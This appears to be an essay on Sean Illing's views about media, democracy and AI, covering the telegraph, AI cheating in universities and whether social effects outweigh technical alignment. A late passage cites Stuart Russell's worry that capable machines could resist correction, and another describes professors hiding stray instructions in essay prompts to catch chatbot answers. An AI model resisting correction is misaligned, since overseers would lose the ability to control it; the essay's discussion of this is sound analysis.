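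Illing thinks instability is normal and the calm decades after the Second World War were the exception. He explained why in the Vox Conversations episode *Free speech is essential for democracy. Could it also be democracy’s downfall?* (2022), in which the *Washington Post* columnist Margaret Sullivan interviewed him. In the postwar decades, he said, a small number of media gatekeepers kept public debate within accepted norms. Now everyone has the power of mass communication, and people can "shop for your preferred version of reality". He said the age of liberal democracy was over, but denied that liberal democracy itself was dead. Ophir (2023), reviewing the book, compares the process to an autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself.

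### The telegraph

One of the cases in *The Paradox of Democracy* is the telegraph. In 1844 Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore with the message "What hath God wrought". According to Illing's summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Morse hoped his invention would bind people so closely that it would "put an end to war".

The telegraph brought distant places closer and, together with cheap newspapers known as the penny press, helped spread liberal ideas across Europe. But it also gave politicians and editors a bigger audience for stories about dangerous foreigners and national humiliations, which Illing and his co-author think helped lead Europe towards the First World War. Morse had both tendencies himself. He supported Polish efforts to win independence as a democracy, but he also wrote conspiracy theories about Catholics for a New York newspaper.

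The case is good evidence that inventors are bad at predicting how their inventions will affect politics. It is weaker evidence that the telegraph caused the nationalism that followed, since Europe in 1914 also had rival empires, an arms race and interlocking alliances. By the book's own account, newspapers stirred up chaos after both the American and the French revolutions, but only France went on to the Reign of Terror, so something besides newspapers must explain the difference.

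Illing accepts that new media can help or harm democracy. He told Sullivan that Facebook "gave us both the Arab Spring and QAnon", a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, and that new media come with no guarantees either way. Allowing for both outcomes makes his argument more believable but harder to test, because a democratic uprising and a slide into fascism would both fit it.

His remedies are modest. He thinks civics lessons are mostly a waste of time and would rather secondary schools teach how media technologies work and how people use them to manipulate others. He also wants federal subsidies for local news, which he says citizens trust more than national news because it is closer to their lives. He told Sullivan that this wouldn't come close to solving everything, and that the underlying problem "may not be fixable at all".

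### Has he applied this argument to AI?

Illing is not known to have applied the book's argument to AI, though a reader could easily extend the argument to chatbots. His conversation with Sullivan covers Twitter, Facebook, cable news and online conspiracy theories, but not AI.

He came closest in July 2025, when he introduced an interview about AI and universities by describing the guest's reporting as a story about "what happens when technology moves faster than our institutions can adapt". Illing and Gershberg had made a very similar point in 2022, that media keep evolving faster than politics. But in 2025 he was talking about colleges, and he didn't mention democracy or the book.

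### Yuval Noah Harari on information

Illing interviewed the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari in 2022 and again in September 2024, just after Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. Harari argues that information mainly connects people, and that a shared fiction can do this as well as a fact. He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that more of it leads people to the truth. Printing helped scientists exchange findings, but it also spread a manual for hunting witches.

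Illing had already argued much of this under his own name. In his summary of the book, he wrote that "persuasion, not truth, reigns supreme in a free and open society". Neither man expects a freer flow of information by itself to make people wiser.

They disagree about how new the present danger is. Harari thinks AI breaks with history because a printing press could only copy what people wrote, while AI can produce ideas and make decisions of its own. Illing and Gershberg stress continuity, and Illing writes in his introduction to the Sullivan interview that today's threats to democracy "aren't new at all". But he was writing about social media, months before most people had used a chatbot. He could hold that view and still agree with Harari that AI is different. Establishing where he agreed with Harari and where he resisted would require the recordings of the two interviews.

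### Meghan O'Gieblyn on chatbots and creativity

Illing's two interviews with the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn concern private life more than politics. The first, The Gray Area's *Being human in the age of AI*, came out on 8 May 2023, just over five months after ChatGPT. O'Gieblyn's book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* is about how people use technology to understand themselves. They describe the brain as a computer, then describe computers as thinking and remembering, and over time they can forget that this is a metaphor.

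She and Illing discussed this, along with *transhumanism*, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, and what people want when they turn to a chatbot for companionship. The episode's reading list includes a June 2022 *Washington Post* report about a Google engineer who believed the company's AI had come to life. It also includes an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that whether AI would become conscious was the wrong question. Dennett wanted engineers to build intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues.

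In the later interview, "Is AI creative?", Illing and O'Gieblyn discussed whether a machine can be creative and, separately, whether people are still being creative when a machine helps them. The Gray Area ran it as the first of three episodes on creativity on consecutive days. The episode's description also includes the question of whether AI has already permanently changed people's relationship to the written word.

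Both episode descriptions are almost entirely questions and topics, so they don't establish what Illing thinks a lonely person gets from a chatbot, or whether he would call a machine creative. They do show that he was interested in what people want from machines as early as 2023. He later gave his own clear answer about writing.

### Cheating, writing and thinking

Illing discusses AI's effect on education in The Gray Area's *Is ChatGPT killing higher education?* (2025), with James Walsh, a features writer at *New York* magazine who had spent months interviewing students and professors. In an unusually blunt introduction, Illing writes that more and more students are using AI to do their essays, homework and even exams. He calls the result "a cheating utopia" and adds that it isn't clear anything can be done about it.

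Walsh told him that it is hard to catch students who cheat with AI. Some professors hide an irrelevant instruction in the essay question, such as a mention of broccoli or the singer Dua Lipa, and look for it in the answer. This catches only students who paste the question into a chatbot and never read the result. Detection software gives a probability that a machine wrote the text, but it can't identify a student who asked a chatbot what to argue and then wrote the sentences alone. Even when professors are sure a student cheated, they usually can't prove it.

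Illing said friends who still teach tell him that administrators have left them to work out how to handle AI on their own. During the Covid pandemic, he said, the same administrators changed their institutions drastically and fast. He called AI a "potentially extinction-level threat to the very idea of higher education" and said universities seemed comfortable with a degraded education "as long as the tuition checks are still cashing". He asked Walsh whether this was too harsh, and Walsh said it wasn't.

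Illing won't predict human extinction, but here he applies the word "extinction" to an idea. He means that people could go on buying degrees even as the learning those degrees are supposed to certify disappears.

He also asked whether he and Walsh were just "old people yelling at clouds", since Socrates had worried about the written word too. But he called this "the obligatory question", so he was probably asking it out of duty.

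Illing made his broadest claim near the end, when he asked Walsh whether he feared a society that no longer reads and added that "if we are post-literate, then we're also post-thinking". This concern goes beyond cheating. Students who cheated in the past usually copied someone else's thinking and knew it, but a student who asks a chatbot for both the argument and the sentences may never learn what it is like to think the problem through.

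The evidence for so large a claim is thin. Walsh's reporting consists of interviews, and his figure that at least half the students in a Wisconsin library were using ChatGPT is one student's impression. Some of those students may have been checking a definition. Walsh also met a UCLA professor of comparative literature who had used AI to produce her textbook and called the course her best ever, though he considered her an outlier. People can also think without writing, as Socrates did. Illing's narrower point, that an essay no longer proves the student did the thinking, is stronger. This is a serious problem for a university whether or not society as a whole is becoming less thoughtful.

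### Do social effects matter more to him than technical alignment?

Illing spends more time on the social effects of AI than on technical alignment, but he is not known to have argued that they matter more. A simpler explanation is that he is a political theorist who has written about media, and many of his guests are writers with books about culture. He has also interviewed Stuart Russell about control and Kelsey Piper about alignment.

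Other writers do rank AI's present harms above the risk of extinction. The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, says flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity and that what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the idea of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and say it is a scandal that the idea still shapes the debate. Illing shares their interest in institutions and power, but unlike them he hasn't dismissed the danger of extinction.

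*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest version of a view that starts from society. It sets out the "normal technology" story that Sigal Samuel contrasts with the doomers' story. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades, because there are separate limits on how fast researchers can invent methods, companies can then turn those methods into products, and people and organizations can then adopt the products and change how they work.

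Like Illing, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a choice between utopia and catastrophe, but they are much more confident than he is. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, while Illing leaves the question open. They also expect change to be slow enough for institutions to do much to shape it, whereas he described universities as falling behind. Students took up ChatGPT within three years of its release. That doesn't refute a forecast that change will take decades, because a hospital can't start using a chatbot in an afternoon as a student can, but it does show that some institutions will have much less time than others to adapt.

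An obvious objection to putting politics first is that laws and elections can govern AI only if someone can make the systems follow instructions. If Russell is right that capable machines could resist correction, it hardly matters whether a parliament or a billionaire gives the orders. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this objection by denying that control will be so difficult, but Illing can't do the same because he doesn't claim to know how difficult it will be.

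But a system can be perfectly controllable and still serve the wrong people. If researchers solved alignment, Illing's complaint that few people have a say over AI would still hold, and those few would have more reliable tools. Walsh gave him a small example. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Walsh said OpenAI had a very effective way to watermark its text, which would let teachers recognize it, but hadn't released it. He suspected that the company didn't want to put off students. If he was right, the problem was what OpenAI wanted rather than its control of the technology.

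In April 2026 Illing interviewed the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson about Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage and grew into a wider push to bring AI into warfare. According to Vox Media, they discussed what it means to keep a "human in the loop", or to have a person involved in the machine's decisions. A targeting system that always follows that person's orders is safe in the technical sense, but it can still kill the wrong people if an order is bad or the person has only seconds to check it.

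Both points are sound, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how they fit together. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of keeping advanced AI under control, and whoever controls it then has a 50% chance of using it well. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect control would raise that to 50%. Adding the same ten points to the chance of good use would raise it to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, so effort would be better spent on politics. If the two starting figures were swapped, effort would be better spent on alignment. People who put politics first and people who put alignment first disagree largely because they estimate these two chances differently, and Illing hasn't estimated either.
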